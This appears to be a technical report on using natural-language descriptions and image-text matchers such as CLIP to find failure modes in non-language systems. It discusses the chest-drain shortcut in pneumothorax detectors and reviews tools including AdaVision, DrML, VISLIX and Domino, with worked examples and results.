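# Using natural language to search for failure modes in systems that do not use language

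## The systems, the failures and the role of words

Many machine-learning systems neither read nor write. An image classifier turns pixels into a score, and a robot controller turns sensor readings into motor commands. An auditor can still describe a suspected weakness in words, such as "cyclists photographed at night", and use a second program to find or make cases that fit the description. If the system fails on those cases much more often than on others, the auditor has found a weakness and already has a description of it.

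### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a neural network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, labeled for 14 diseases. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then marked whether each pneumothorax in the test set had a drain, and the team scored the network on each group separately.

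The measure was the AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.87 over all pneumothoraces, 0.94 for those with a drain in the image, and 0.77 for those without one. Patients with a drain have already been diagnosed and treated, so the network performed worse on the patients it could have helped most.

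Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) found the gap again with a different collection, CheXpert, in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*. They trained networks on CheXpert and tested them on 300 X-rays without pneumothorax and 300 with it, changing only how many of the pneumothorax cases had drains. The AUC was 0.85 when all of them had drains and 0.77 when none did.

Such a gap does not quite prove that a network uses the drain, since untreated collapses might be harder to see. A later experiment gives stronger evidence. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) deliberately skewed their training data so that three quarters of the collapsed lungs had a drain and three quarters of the other X-rays had none. On a small test set where drain and disease disagreed, the network's AUC was 0.23, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. It usually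 ranked X-rays with a drain but no collapsed lung above those with a collapsed lung but no drain, which cannot happen just because untreated collapses are harder to see.

The fault is less severe in some detectors. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021) tested a commercial product trained on 124 labelled findings, including drains. Its AUC for ordinary pneumothorax was 0.981, and any drop on patients without drains stayed within the study's preset margin of 0.05. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because most of the authors had ties to the vendor, only 65 of the ordinary pneumothoraces lacked a drain, and the test images came from the same population as the training images. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) also found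 only a small gap, 0.840 against 0.812, in simple classifiers built on a pretrained medical image model.

The fault therefore has to be measured in each system, but published comparisons often leave it out. *U.K. group evaluates CE-marked AI tools for pneumothorax accuracy* (Carey, 2025) reported that nine products certified for the European market detected from 54.3% to 92.5% of collapsed lungs, depending on the product. Those figures do not separate patients with drains from those without.

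### Why the average hides the problem

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 cases of collapsed lung (pneumothorax), 800 with chest drains and 200 without. A classifier that detects 95% of the cases with drains and 60% of those without detects 88% overall. If its rate on the cases without drains fell to 40%, the overall rate would fall only to 84%, because most of the cases have drains. In the test set that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used, 80% of the pneumothorax cases had drains.

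Oakden-Rayner and colleagues named this problem hidden stratification. A class such as "pneumothorax" contains distinct subsets that nobody has recognised or labelled, and a model may do badly on one of them without anyone noticing. Drains are one example, and subtle hip fractures are another. A detector with an AUC of 0.994 found 98.1% of hip fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones.

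A label for drains would have exposed the problem at once, but the NIH collection has none because software extracted only disease labels from the radiologists' reports. As recently as 2026, *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* describes training a separate drain detector to make up for this. Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, in *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (2023), collected about 3,500 labels by hand for the NIH images. Automatic labels take less work to produce but are less reliable. Of five images that Pedersen and colleagues inspected, three were labelled "no drain" but clearly showed one.

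A bigger obstacle than labour is knowing which labels to collect. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, point out that developers must anticipate the relevant errors to collect the right ones. Hospital records may list age, sex and scanner, but *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that an audit based on such records misses anything nobody recorded. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) raises the same problem with the subgroup information that developers usually have.

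Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three remedies. In the first, an expert labels in advance every subset that seems important, which is slow and misses any subset the expert doesn't think of. In the second, an expert reviews the errors, as happened with the drains, but may overlook a rare pattern. In the third, an algorithm clusters the images. On the chest X-rays, clustering produced a high-error group in which 17% of the images had drains and a low-error group in which 84% did. On a set of bone X-rays, it separated little of interest. A person still had to work out what the images in each cluster had in common.

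Written descriptions reduce the work needed to test a suspected cause of failure. An auditor who suspects that drains cause errors can type a description of them, and a program that checks sentences against pictures can give a rough answer the same day, without anyone labelling the images by hand. The idea that drains might be the cause still has to come from the auditor or another source.

### What counts as a failing slice

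The **audited system** is the model or controller whose failures an auditor wants to find, here the pneumothorax classifier. It neither takes nor produces text. The **matcher** is the separate model or program that decides whether a case fits a written description. A **slice** is a set of cases that share a describable property, such as chest X-rays without a drain. A **hypothesis** is a written description of a slice where the auditor suspects the system does worse. If the system's failure rate in that slice is well above its usual rate, the slice reveals a **failure mode**, a recurring kind of error.

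"Well above" needs a number. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, give the condition in this form:

E[ℓ(h(X), Y) | S = 1] < E[ℓ(h(X), Y) | S = 0] − ε

X is an input, Y its correct label and h(X) the system's answer. S is 1 inside the slice and 0 outside it. The score ℓ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the average score is the accuracy. A slice fails when accuracy inside it is lower than accuracy outside it by more than the margin ε. In the invented example above, accuracy on collapsed lungs is 60% inside the no-drain slice and 95% outside it. That gap of 35 percentage points exceeds the 10-point margin that Eyuboglu and colleagues used in their experiments.

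The choice of margin depends on the application. A nine-point gap would pass the test, but it might still be intolerable in an emergency department if the errors are missed collapsed lungs.

A model that relies on drains to detect collapsed lungs can miss collapsed lungs without drains and raise false alarms on healthy lungs with drains. A search may find either of these failing slices.

The inequality alone is too easy to satisfy, because anyone can group a system's mistakes together and report 0% accuracy on them. Plumb and colleagues therefore also require coherence, meaning that the cases fit one description that people understand. A written hypothesis makes this requirement easier to meet, because the description exists before anyone looks at the errors.

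### How a program compares a picture with a sentence

One kind of matcher turns pictures and sentences into vectors (lists of numbers) and measures how close the vectors are. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known example, CLIP. It consists of two neural networks trained together on 400 million images from the internet and the text that accompanied each one. The image encoder converts a picture into a vector, and the text encoder converts a caption into a vector of the same length.

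Before training, the vectors are meaningless. Each training step takes a batch of N image-caption pairs and computes the similarity of every image to every caption, which gives N × N scores. It then adjusts both encoders to raise the scores of the N true pairs and lower the other N² − N. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each step made about a billion comparisons.

The score is the cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors a and b:

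cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results; the bottom multiplies their lengths. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 opposite directions. Real encoders use hundreds of numbers per vector, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Take a batch of two pairs, partway through training:

| | "a dog on grass" (3, 4) | "a red bus" (5, 0) |
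|---|---|---|
| Photo of the dog (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Photo of the bus (4, −3) | 0.00 | 0.80 |

The sum for the dog photo and its own caption is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 24/25 = 0.96. CLIP multiplies these scores by a learned factor, initially about 14, and converts each row and each column into probabilities. The correct caption gets 91% in the top row. The two photos tie at 50% each in the right-hand column, so "a red bus" does not yet match the bus photo any better than the dog photo. The next adjustment turns the dog photo's vector away from that caption and the bus photo's vector towards it.

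Many such steps produce a **joint embedding**, a single space in which matching pictures and text lie close together. It also works for sentences that were never used as captions. An auditor can encode "a chest X-ray with a chest drain", compute its similarity to every stored image and sort the images by score. The scores only rank the images, so the auditor still has to decide where in the list the images with drains end.

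General web images prepare a model poorly for radiology, so researchers have trained CLIP-type models on X-rays and their reports instead. These models can share the flaw an auditor is looking for. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six of them on pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and five scored better when the patients had drains. When an auditor searches for collapsed lungs without drains, such a model may therefore miss the images they need. The word "without" adds another difficulty. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) found that image-text models often performed at chance level on negated descriptions, and *Not Just What's There* (2026) still treats this as an open problem.

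A **vision-language model** (VLM) takes an image and text together and can answer questions about the image, so the auditor can ask it whether a drain is visible. Many papers also call CLIP-type models VLMs, but this report uses the narrower sense because comparing vectors and answering questions go wrong in different ways.

### The steps of a search

Searches of this kind share four steps, whatever the system:

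1. Obtain a hypothesis, from an auditor's experience, from a language model or from past errors.
2. Find stored cases that match it, or make new ones with an image generator or a simulator.
3. Run the audited system on those cases.
4. Compare its failure rate there with its rate on other cases.

The order can vary. Domino, the method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, groups the errors first and finds words for each group afterwards.

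A mistake at the second step carries through to the last. In the earlier example of 1,000 collapsed lungs, if the matcher picks out 200 as having no drain but is wrong about 40 of them, the classifier appears to find 67% of the undrained cases instead of 60%, and about 93% of the rest instead of 95%. The measured gap shrinks from 35 points to 26, though the classifier has not changed. With a worse matcher or a milder fault, the gap could drop below the margin.

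The same steps apply beyond still images. Eyuboglu and colleagues also audited classifiers of electrical brain recordings. In robotics, the audited system is usually a **policy**, a rule (generally learned) that maps what the robot observes to its next action. A **rollout** is one recorded run from a starting state to the end of the task, and a slice might be all rollouts in which the cup starts near the edge of the table.

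This report covers systems that neither take in nor produce language, so only the auditor and the matcher use words. These systems include image classifiers, object detectors, medical imaging models, driving controllers and robot policies. A classifier built on an encoder trained with captions also qualifies, provided the finished product takes only images. Captioning models are excluded because they output text, and robots that follow spoken or written instructions are excluded because the phrasing of an instruction can itself cause the failure.

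Three questions bear on every method. One is **coverage**, the share of a system's real failure modes that the search could find or did find. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* reports that the best method in its tests still missed over 60% of the failing slices. The researchers could compute that figure only because they had planted the slices, whereas nobody has a full list of an ordinary system's failures.

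Poor coverage matters most when a search finds nothing. An auditor who tries fifty descriptions but never thinks of tubes will report nothing about drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues called average scores "falsely reassuring", and a search that finds few or no failures can create the same **false reassurance**, meaning unwarranted confidence in the system.

The wording of a query can also affect the results. *CLIP*, OpenAI's own account of the model of that name, says that the model's classifiers "can be sensitive to wording or phrasing". An auditor with a single concern could write "no chest drain", "no tubes visible" or "untreated pneumothorax". These phrases describe different sets of patients, and a matcher may return different images for each.

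## Retrieving cases that match a written description

An auditor who suspects that a detector misses stop signs in snow can search an unlabelled image collection for examples. A program ranks the images by how close their CLIP vectors are to the vector of a description such as "a stop sign covered in snow". The auditor then runs the detector on the top-ranked images and marks each one as a pass, a fail or off-topic. Off-topic images are retrieval errors, so the auditor leaves them out when assessing the detector.

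The image vectors do not depend on the description, so the program computes them once and reuses them. Each new description then requires one run of the text encoder and one search through the stored vectors. Checking the system's answers is the slow part, because an unlabelled collection contains no correct answers and someone has to look at each retrieved picture to decide whether the system got it right.

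### Moving the search towards failures

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduces AdaVision, a tool built around these steps. AdaVision searches LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned images from the web. It needs only the audited system's answers, so it also works on commercial services that keep their models private. Gao and colleagues call each written description a topic.

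Searching by text alone tends to return easy pictures. In one test, ViT-H/14, a large image classifier, failed on only 1.3% of the matching pictures found by searching for "a photo of a banana" and five similar phrases. It failed on 11.5% of the pictures of the same six objects in ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because ImageNet accepts only one answer even when a picture shows several objects. Still, the pictures closest to a plain phrase are probably typical ones, and a good classifier rarely fails on those.

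AdaVision therefore changes its query after the first round of marking. It draws up to three of the on-topic images that the user has already marked, with a preference for failures. Each image's chance of selection is proportional to

w = 1 − y · s

Here y is 1 for a pass and −1 for a fail, and s is the system's confidence in its answer, from 0 to 1. A wrong answer with confidence 0.9 has a weight of 1.9, and a right answer with the same confidence has a weight of 0.1, so AdaVision picks the wrongly answered image 19 times as often. It then takes an average of the chosen images' vectors, with random weights, to get a single vector q_i.

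The new query q lies somewhere between q_i and the vector of the written topic, q_t:

q = [sin((1 − λ)α) / sin α] · q_i + [sin(λα) / sin α] · q_t

The angle between the two vectors is α, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. When λ is 0, the query is q_i, and the search returns pictures that resemble earlier failures, regardless of the topic's wording. When λ is 1, the query is q_t, and the search is the original text search. Values in between rotate the query from q_i toward q_t by an angle of λα. For example, if the vectors are 60 degrees apart and λ is 0.25, the query is 15 degrees from q_i and 45 degrees from q_t. This is called spherical interpolation because the query moves along an arc instead of a straight line.

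If the user starts with "stop sign" and the first failures all show snow, later queries will drift towards snowy signs even though the user never typed "snow". The user can then rename the topic to match. The search can also drift away from stop signs, which is one reason results can be marked off-topic. AdaVision drops any result whose cosine similarity to an earlier image exceeds 0.9, so that near-copies of one photograph are not counted as separate failures.

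Two small classifiers then reorder the results. One learns from the user's marks to predict whether an image will pass or fail, and the other predicts whether it is off-topic. Each takes the image's CLIP vector joined to the CLIP vector of the system's answer, such as the word "microwave". AdaVision retrains both after every round, in less than a second, and puts the most likely failures at the top and the likely off-topic images at the bottom. Once the predictions look reliable, the user can skip the images that the first classifier predicts will pass.

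When a topic stops yielding failures, AdaVision uses GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to suggest new topics. It first sends GPT-3 templates filled in with the object's name. One begins "List some unexpected places to see a", and another asks for conditions that would make the object hard to see. A second request combines the answers with the topics that have produced the most failures so far, with the worst topics last because GPT-3 gave more weight to the end of its prompt. The user chooses which suggestions to pursue, so a bad one wastes only the time spent reading it.

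### What forty testers found

Gao and colleagues recruited 40 people who had taken a graduate course in machine learning, computer vision or language processing. Sixteen tested ViT-H/14 on bananas and brooms, two categories on which it was about 90% accurate. Another sixteen tested Google's Cloud Vision object detector on bicycles and stop signs. The other eight tested a captioning model, which produces text, unlike the systems considered here, but the totals below include these eight participants.

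Each tester did two rounds of 15 to 20 minutes on different categories, in random order. They used all of AdaVision in one round and only search by the text vector in the other, without the adaptive queries, the small classifiers or GPT-3's suggestions. They had to find as many failing topics as they could, and a topic counted as a "bug" once they had found ten failures in it, or eight for the detector.

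With the full tool, testers found nearly twice as many failures. Twenty-eight of the 40 found at least one bug, compared with 16 in the plain round, and 12 found two or more, compared with one. Some bugs suggested a likely cause. ViT-H/14 tended to label bananas on a kitchen countertop "microwave" and pictures with a witch's hat "cauldron". Cloud Vision missed stop signs and bicycles partly covered by snow.

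The plain round lacked three features at once, so its results don't show how much each one helped. A smaller experiment isolated the adaptive queries. One of the researchers marked the top 100 results for 12 broad topics under each kind of search, and the adaptive search found more failures once it had a few to work from. Of the 34 testers who used the topic suggestions, 24 told Gao and colleagues that they were helpful.

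This study defines a "bug" by the number of failures rather than their rate. Ten failures among billions of images prove little about how often the system fails on a topic, especially when the search was looking for failures. Gao and colleagues therefore drew new images for some of the topics, and the system failed on these two to three times as often as on the slices that Domino described.

Twelve of the 40 testers found no bugs in 20 minutes, even with the full tool, although other people found several in the same systems. An auditor who relied on one of those twelve would have missed these bugs.

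### Repairing the classifier

The images in a slice can also be used as training data. Gao and colleagues took 30 failing topics, five for each of six objects, and briefly retrained ViT-H/14 on 20 images from each topic. For comparison, they retrained another copy on 600 ordinary pictures of the same six objects. The table gives each version's accuracy in percent.

| Test images | Before | After ordinary pictures | After failing topics |
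|---|---|---|---|
| Treated topics, new images from LAION-5B | 72.6 | 82.5 | 91.2 |
| Treated topics, images from Google | 76.7 | 82.9 | 90.6 |
| Twelve other failing topics, same objects | 61.0 | 65.6 | 74.7 |
| All of ImageNet | 88.4 | 88.5 | 88.4 |

Accuracy on the treated topics rose by 18.6 points, but ordinary pictures alone raised it by 9.9. About half of the gain therefore came from training on more web pictures of things like bananas and brooms, and the rest from finding pictures that matched the topics. Accuracy also rose on Google's images, which suggests that the classifier did not merely adapt to the style of LAION-5B.

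This kind of repair can introduce new errors. For example, a classifier that learns to answer "banana" for countertops might stop recognising microwaves. The team tested for this on 19 contrasting topics, including kitchens that did contain a microwave, and accuracy barely changed from its initial 91.3%.

The experiment covered six objects, one classifier and one round of testing. Detectors would need more work, because a pass or fail mark does not include the location of a missed bicycle. Someone would have to draw bounding boxes before retraining could start.

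### Giving an image classifier sentences instead of pictures

AdaVision can test only cases that somebody has photographed. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language* (Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues, 2023) introduces DrML, a method that avoids this limit for one family of classifiers by giving the classifier a sentence's vector instead of an image's.

An auditor can test a classifier with text instead of images if it consists of an encoder such as CLIP's and a small final part trained on the encoder's image vectors. The final part takes a list of numbers and returns a label. CLIP's text encoder produces lists of the same length, so the final part can also label the text "a photo of a duck in a forest". A classifier trained from scratch on pixels can't take text this way, so the method excludes many systems that an auditor might want to test, including the chest X-ray network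 of Oakden-Rayner and colleagues.

It is not obvious that the answers will mean anything, because a photograph's vector does not coincide with its caption's even after training. All the image vectors lie in one region of the space and all the text vectors in another, and researchers call the distance between them the modality gap. If x is an image's vector, y its caption's vector and g the gap between them, then x = y + g. A linear classifier multiplies its input by a set of weights w, so its score for the image is

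w · x = w · y + w · g

The image and the caption get the same score if w · g is zero. Zhang and colleagues proved that w · g is zero under certain conditions, chiefly that the gap is the same for every pair and at right angles to all the directions in which images differ. A weight along the gap then cannot help to separate the training images, and the usual training penalty on large weights removes it. The arrangement is like a building with photographs on the upper floor and each caption directly below its photograph. A rule that depends only on position within a floor gives a photograph and its caption the same score.

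Real encoders meet these conditions approximately. Zhang and colleagues compared the direction of each gap with the direction of the average gap on MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs of 80 kinds of object. The cosine similarity was 0.94 for whole classes and 0.70 for single image-caption pairs, so a sentence represents a kind of picture better than it represents a particular picture.

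A linear classifier trained on the photographs had an F1 score, which balances missed objects against false alarms, of 68% on photographs and 54% on captions. Subtracting the average image vector from each image's vector and the average text vector from each caption's vector closed most of this gap, raising the caption score to 62%. Some loss is unavoidable because a caption rarely mentions everything in the picture.

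To search for failures, the auditor lists attributes that might matter, such as bird species and places, and a program combines them into many sentences. The classifier processes each sentence, and the average probability it gives to the correct label serves as its predicted accuracy on that slice. Zhang and colleagues tested these predictions on three datasets in which they knew or had planted the weakness:

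- In Waterbirds, 95% of the waterbirds in the training images appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land.
- In FairFace, the task is to classify gender from a face. The training images followed the racial make-up of the state of Montana, so some groups were rare.
- In dSpritesV, the task is to name a shape, and the training images contained only orange triangles and green squares.

Across slices, the predictions correlated fairly well with measured performance, at 0.68 on Waterbirds, 0.72 on FairFace and 0.79 on dSpritesV, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. Predictions based on 20 artificial pictures per slice, made with an image generator of the time, reached only 0.59, 0.54 and 0.53. The sentences had to be written with care, because using one crude sentence per slice gave a correlation of 0.10 on FairFace.

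A correlation can hide large errors on single slices, as the main results show:

| Slice | Accuracy predicted from text | Accuracy on images |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 33% | 32% |
| Landbirds on water | 70% | 65% |
| Black faces | 91% | 90% |
| White faces | 94% | 96% |
| Green triangles | 16% | 6% |
| Orange squares | 30% | 3% |
| Pink triangles | 50% | 99% |
| Red triangles | 57% | 100% |

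On Waterbirds, the text predictions came within five points of the true values. On dSpritesV, they correctly ranked green triangles and orange squares lowest, but they also flagged pink and red triangles, which the classifier recognised almost perfectly. Zhang and colleagues list pink triangles as a correctly identified slice, though by the measured accuracy they are a false alarm. A low score from DrML is therefore a reason to find or make a few real pictures, but it cannot replace them.

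Sentences also make it easy to change one detail at a time. Adding "ocean" to descriptions of birds raised the predicted probability of "waterbird" by 0.31, averaged over many combinations of the other attributes. An auditor measuring this with photographs would need a large set of bird photos with every background labelled.

The team also used sentences to repair the Waterbirds classifier. They continued training it on sentences about the failing slices, with no new images, and its accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 32% to 56%. A training method that used labels for every background reached 74%.

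DrML works only for attributes that people can describe in words and that the encoder can represent. Zhang and colleagues name texture and the orientation of objects as hard cases.

### Interactive tools of 2025

AdaVision gives its user a ranked list of pictures. Two tools from 2025 also help the user work out why the system fails on those pictures.

*VibE* (2025), a tool from Apple, has four stages: reviewing the model's overall performance, searching for low-scoring subgroups, generating possible causes, and checking those causes. The user can search for a concept by cosine similarity, much as in AdaVision. GPT-4 proposes causes, and VibE ranks them by AUC, which measures how well each one separates one group of images from another. In the last stage, which AdaVision lacks, VibE compares subgroups with confidence intervals around their scores, so the user can see when a gap might be due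 to chance.

A confidence interval cannot show whether the matcher found what the user asked for. If a search for "makeup" returned mostly pictures of women, poor accuracy on those pictures might be due to makeup, gender or something else that varies with both, so the user could wrongly attribute a real accuracy gap to makeup.

Object detectors pose another problem, because a single vector for a whole street scene cannot represent the one car in ten that the detector misses. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) instead cuts out each missed object and each false alarm, together with a surrounding region twice as large. A vision-language model answers questions about these cut-outs, such as what the weather is like and whether anything blocks the view. A language model may ask up to ten further questions, and then writes a short explanation of the error.

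VISLIX compares the user's description with these explanations rather than with the pictures. The description and the explanations are both text, so the modality gap no longer matters, but the search now depends on whether the explanations are true. One explanation was that a dog detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of a dog, when the more likely cause of the error was that they hid part of the dog.

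One of the six driving-assistance engineers and researchers who tested VISLIX noticed snow in some pictures and typed "Car in the snow weather". The expert then moved a slider that sets how closely an explanation must match the typed text, until the slice held five false alarms and eight missed cars. For this slice, VISLIX reported a precision of 0.38 (the share of detections that were real cars) and a recall of 0.27 (the share of real cars that the detector found), compared with about 0.80 and 0.78 for the whole validation set.

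The figures imply that the slice contained only three correct detections, so the failure may be less severe than it looks. VISLIX writes explanations only for errors, so the typed query can find only errors. It separately adds correct detections whose image vectors lie close enough to those of the errors. If the detector had found other cars in snow whose vectors fell outside that distance, the true recall would be higher. The expert's finding is a hypothesis worth testing on more snow pictures, which VISLIX cannot supply because it searches only the validation set.

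The tool helped improve a detector of people. Yan and colleagues took eight slices that the experts had saved for this detector and trained it for one more pass on images that resembled them. Its mean average precision, a standard overall score for detectors, rose from 75.4% to between 78% and 79%. Another pass over the original training data instead lowered the score to 72.7%, so the choice of images mattered. The experts also found that some apparent errors were mistakes in the labels, where the detector had correctly found a car that the labeller had missed.

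### Where retrieval breaks down

Retrieval works best on everyday photographs. Gao and colleagues warn that LAION-5B may not suit medical or satellite images, and that CLIP probably represents them less well. An auditor in these fields needs a different image collection and a different encoder. The tests on chest drains showed that encoders trained on X-rays also have faults.

A matcher can make mistakes even with simple nouns. In one session with *ProbeScout* (2026), a general image search tool, a user was looking for pictures of sheep-shearing, and the matcher gave high scores for "sheep" to images of horses and cattle. *ProbeScout* lets users correct the matcher with positive and negative examples. Errors like this are easy to see and mark as off-topic.

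Relations between objects cause more trouble. Citing earlier research, Gao and colleagues note that CLIP performs worse as descriptions grow more complex, particularly when they contain several relations that cannot be reversed, such as who is carrying whom. Later encoders still have this problem. In *Where Compositionality Hides*, Anudeep and Poddar (2026) tested five encoders on Winoground, a benchmark of 400 sets, each with two pictures and two captions built from the same words. The version of CLIP in AdaVision ranked the right picture first for both captions in 10.5% of the sets, and the best of the five encoders did so in 16.5%, both below the 25% expected from guessing.

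The results are worse than guessing because one picture is often closer to both captions, so it comes first in both searches. Anudeep and Poddar's correction for this requires both captions, but an auditor normally has only one. Winoground is deliberately difficult, and the reversed scene may be rare in an ordinary search. Still, an auditor who searches for "a truck towing a car" should expect to see cars towing things as well, and will spend more time marking the results.

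The collection may also lack the case. When Gao and colleagues checked Domino's slice descriptions, they found no matching picture in LAION-5B for three of them, including "a photo of primate and broom". The collection has also stopped growing. LAION (2024), the organisation behind it, withdrew it in December 2023 after a researcher found links to suspected child sexual abuse material, and released a cleaned version of 5.5 billion pairs in August 2024. That version contains nothing from after September 2022, so an auditor cannot use it to test a detector on a vehicle that first appeared in 2024.

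A missing case is easy to overlook because a similarity search returns results even when nothing in the collection matches the description. If the collection has no picture of a monkey with a broom, the top results may show only a monkey or only a broom, and the classifier may get all of them right. In AdaVision, the user would mark these results as off-topic and could see that the description remained untested. A program that ran the same search without a person checking the matches would count the correct classifications as passes.

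## Grouping errors first and describing them afterwards

An auditor who starts from a description can test only what someone has thought to describe. An auditor can instead run the system on a labelled test set, use an algorithm to group similar mistakes, and then describe each group in words. Researchers call this **slice discovery**, the search for slices with high error rates when no labels mark them in advance.

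The auditor no longer has to guess that drains or snow might matter, but every case now needs a correct label, and the method can't find a weakness that no case in the test set exposes.

### How Domino forms its groups

Domino, the method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, has three steps: embed, slice and describe. In the embedding step, an encoder such as CLIP's turns every test case into a vector in a joint embedding space. The encoder is separate from the audited system, so Domino needs nothing from that system except its answers.

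The slicing step fits a mixture model, which treats the cases as if they came from several hidden groups. Each group has its own centre and spread in the embedding, its own mix of correct labels and its own mix of answers from the audited system. Domino adjusts all of these to make the observed cases as probable as possible, which means maximising

L = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

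The outer sum runs over the cases and the inner sum over the groups. P(Sⱼ) is the share of all cases that belong to group j. The other terms are the probabilities, within that group, of the case's vector zᵢ, its correct label yᵢ and the system's answer ŷᵢ. The program works towards a solution by alternating between estimating how likely each case is to belong to each group and using those estimates to recalculate the groups.

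The weight γ sets how much errors count relative to coherence when the groups are formed. Suppose the system has missed a car, which could belong to either of two groups of equal size with the same share of cars. The car looks more like the pictures in group A, so its vector is 20 times as probable there as in group B. The system answers "not a car" for 10% of group A and 80% of group B. With γ = 0, only appearance counts, and the odds favour A by 20 to 1. With γ = 1, the odds are multiplied by 0.1/0.8, which leaves them at 2.5 to 1 in favour of A. With γ = 10, the eightfold difference in answers becomes 8¹⁰, or about a billion, which far outweighs the factor of 20, so the car is assigned to B.

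Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10 in their experiments. They advise lowering it when the slices look incoherent and raising it when the slices contain too few errors. A weight of 10 is less lopsided than the example suggests, because real vectors are long (128 numbers even after Domino shortens them) and differences in appearance can also produce very large ratios.

The model describes successes as well as failures, so Domino fits 25 groups and keeps those in which labels and answers differ most. If 90% of a group are cars and the system answers "car" for 20% of the group, the difference is |0.2 − 0.9| + |0.8 − 0.1| = 1.4, out of a possible 2. A group with equal numbers of missed cars and false alarms would score 0, because the number of "car" answers would equal the number of cars. Domino makes such groups less likely by starting from groups that each contain almost only one kind of result,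 such as missed cars.

### Finding the words by subtraction

The last step needs a list of candidate phrases. For ImageNet, Eyuboglu and colleagues put each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia into the template "a photo of". For celebrity portraits, they used a language model to fill the gaps in 30 templates, and for chest X-rays they used passages from 159,830 doctors' reports.

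To describe a slice, Domino takes its average image vector, subtracts the average vector of the slice's most common class, and chooses the phrase closest to what remains. Without the subtraction, the closest phrase for a slice of missed cars would probably be "a photo of a car", which the auditor already knows.

Suppose the slice contains photographs taken inside cars, its average vector is (6, 2), and the average of all cars is (6, 0). The difference is (0, 2). The table shows each phrase's dot product with the slice average and with the difference.

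| Phrase | Vector | With the slice average | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a car" | (5, 0) | 30 | 0 |
| "a photo of an interior" | (3, 4) | 26 | 8 |
| "a photo of a road" | (4, −3) | 18 | −6 |

The plain average selects "car", and the subtraction selects "interior".

Domino produced this slice in a real run. In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues used a standard ImageNet network to detect cars in 50,000 photographs. The network had an AUC of 0.998 and made 155 errors. Domino returned slices of car interiors, cars driving off-road, vintage trucks, racing cars and police vehicles, and one with no visible theme. As in the VISLIX tests, some of the errors seemed to be mistakes in the labels.

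### A benchmark of planted failures

To measure coverage, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test settings, each with a dataset, a classifier trained on it and one or more known slices on which the classifier's accuracy was more than 10 points lower. Of these, 984 used photographs, 221 used chest X-rays and 30 used brain recordings (electroencephalograms, or EEGs). The team planted the weaknesses in three ways:

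| Type of slice | How the team planted it | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | A subclass made up only 1% to 10% of its class | 202 |
| Correlated | The label went together with another property, with a correlation of 0.2 to 0.8 | 706 |
| Noisy labels | Between 1% and 30% of the labels in a subclass were wrong | 327 |

In one example of a correlated slice, a classifier learned to detect neckties from pictures in which most people with neckties also wore glasses. It correctly classified 99.1% of the people without neckties, but only about half of those who wore glasses.

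The main measure was Precision@10, the share of the ten top-ranked cases in a discovered slice that belong to the true slice. In the necktie example, all ten showed people with glasses and no tie, so Domino scored 100%. Across the whole benchmark, it identified 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

That figure could be too low as a guide to practice, because a trained classifier may have real weaknesses that nobody planted, and a method gets no credit for finding them. It could also be too high, because the benchmark compares each planted slice only with the discovered slice that matches it best. An auditor who doesn't know the answer has to look through all the discovered slices, including the incoherent ones.

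The team also simulated classifiers whose errors outside the planted slice were random, to remove the unplanted weaknesses. With these simulated classifiers, CLIP's vectors gave an average Precision@10 of 0.57 on photographs, nine points better than BiT, an encoder trained on images without captions. With real trained classifiers, CLIP and BiT did equally well, and both beat the classifier's own internal vectors by nearly 15 points. So for photographs, the gain in realistic settings came from using a good separate encoder. Language was still needed to name the slices, but there is no sign that it helped to find them.

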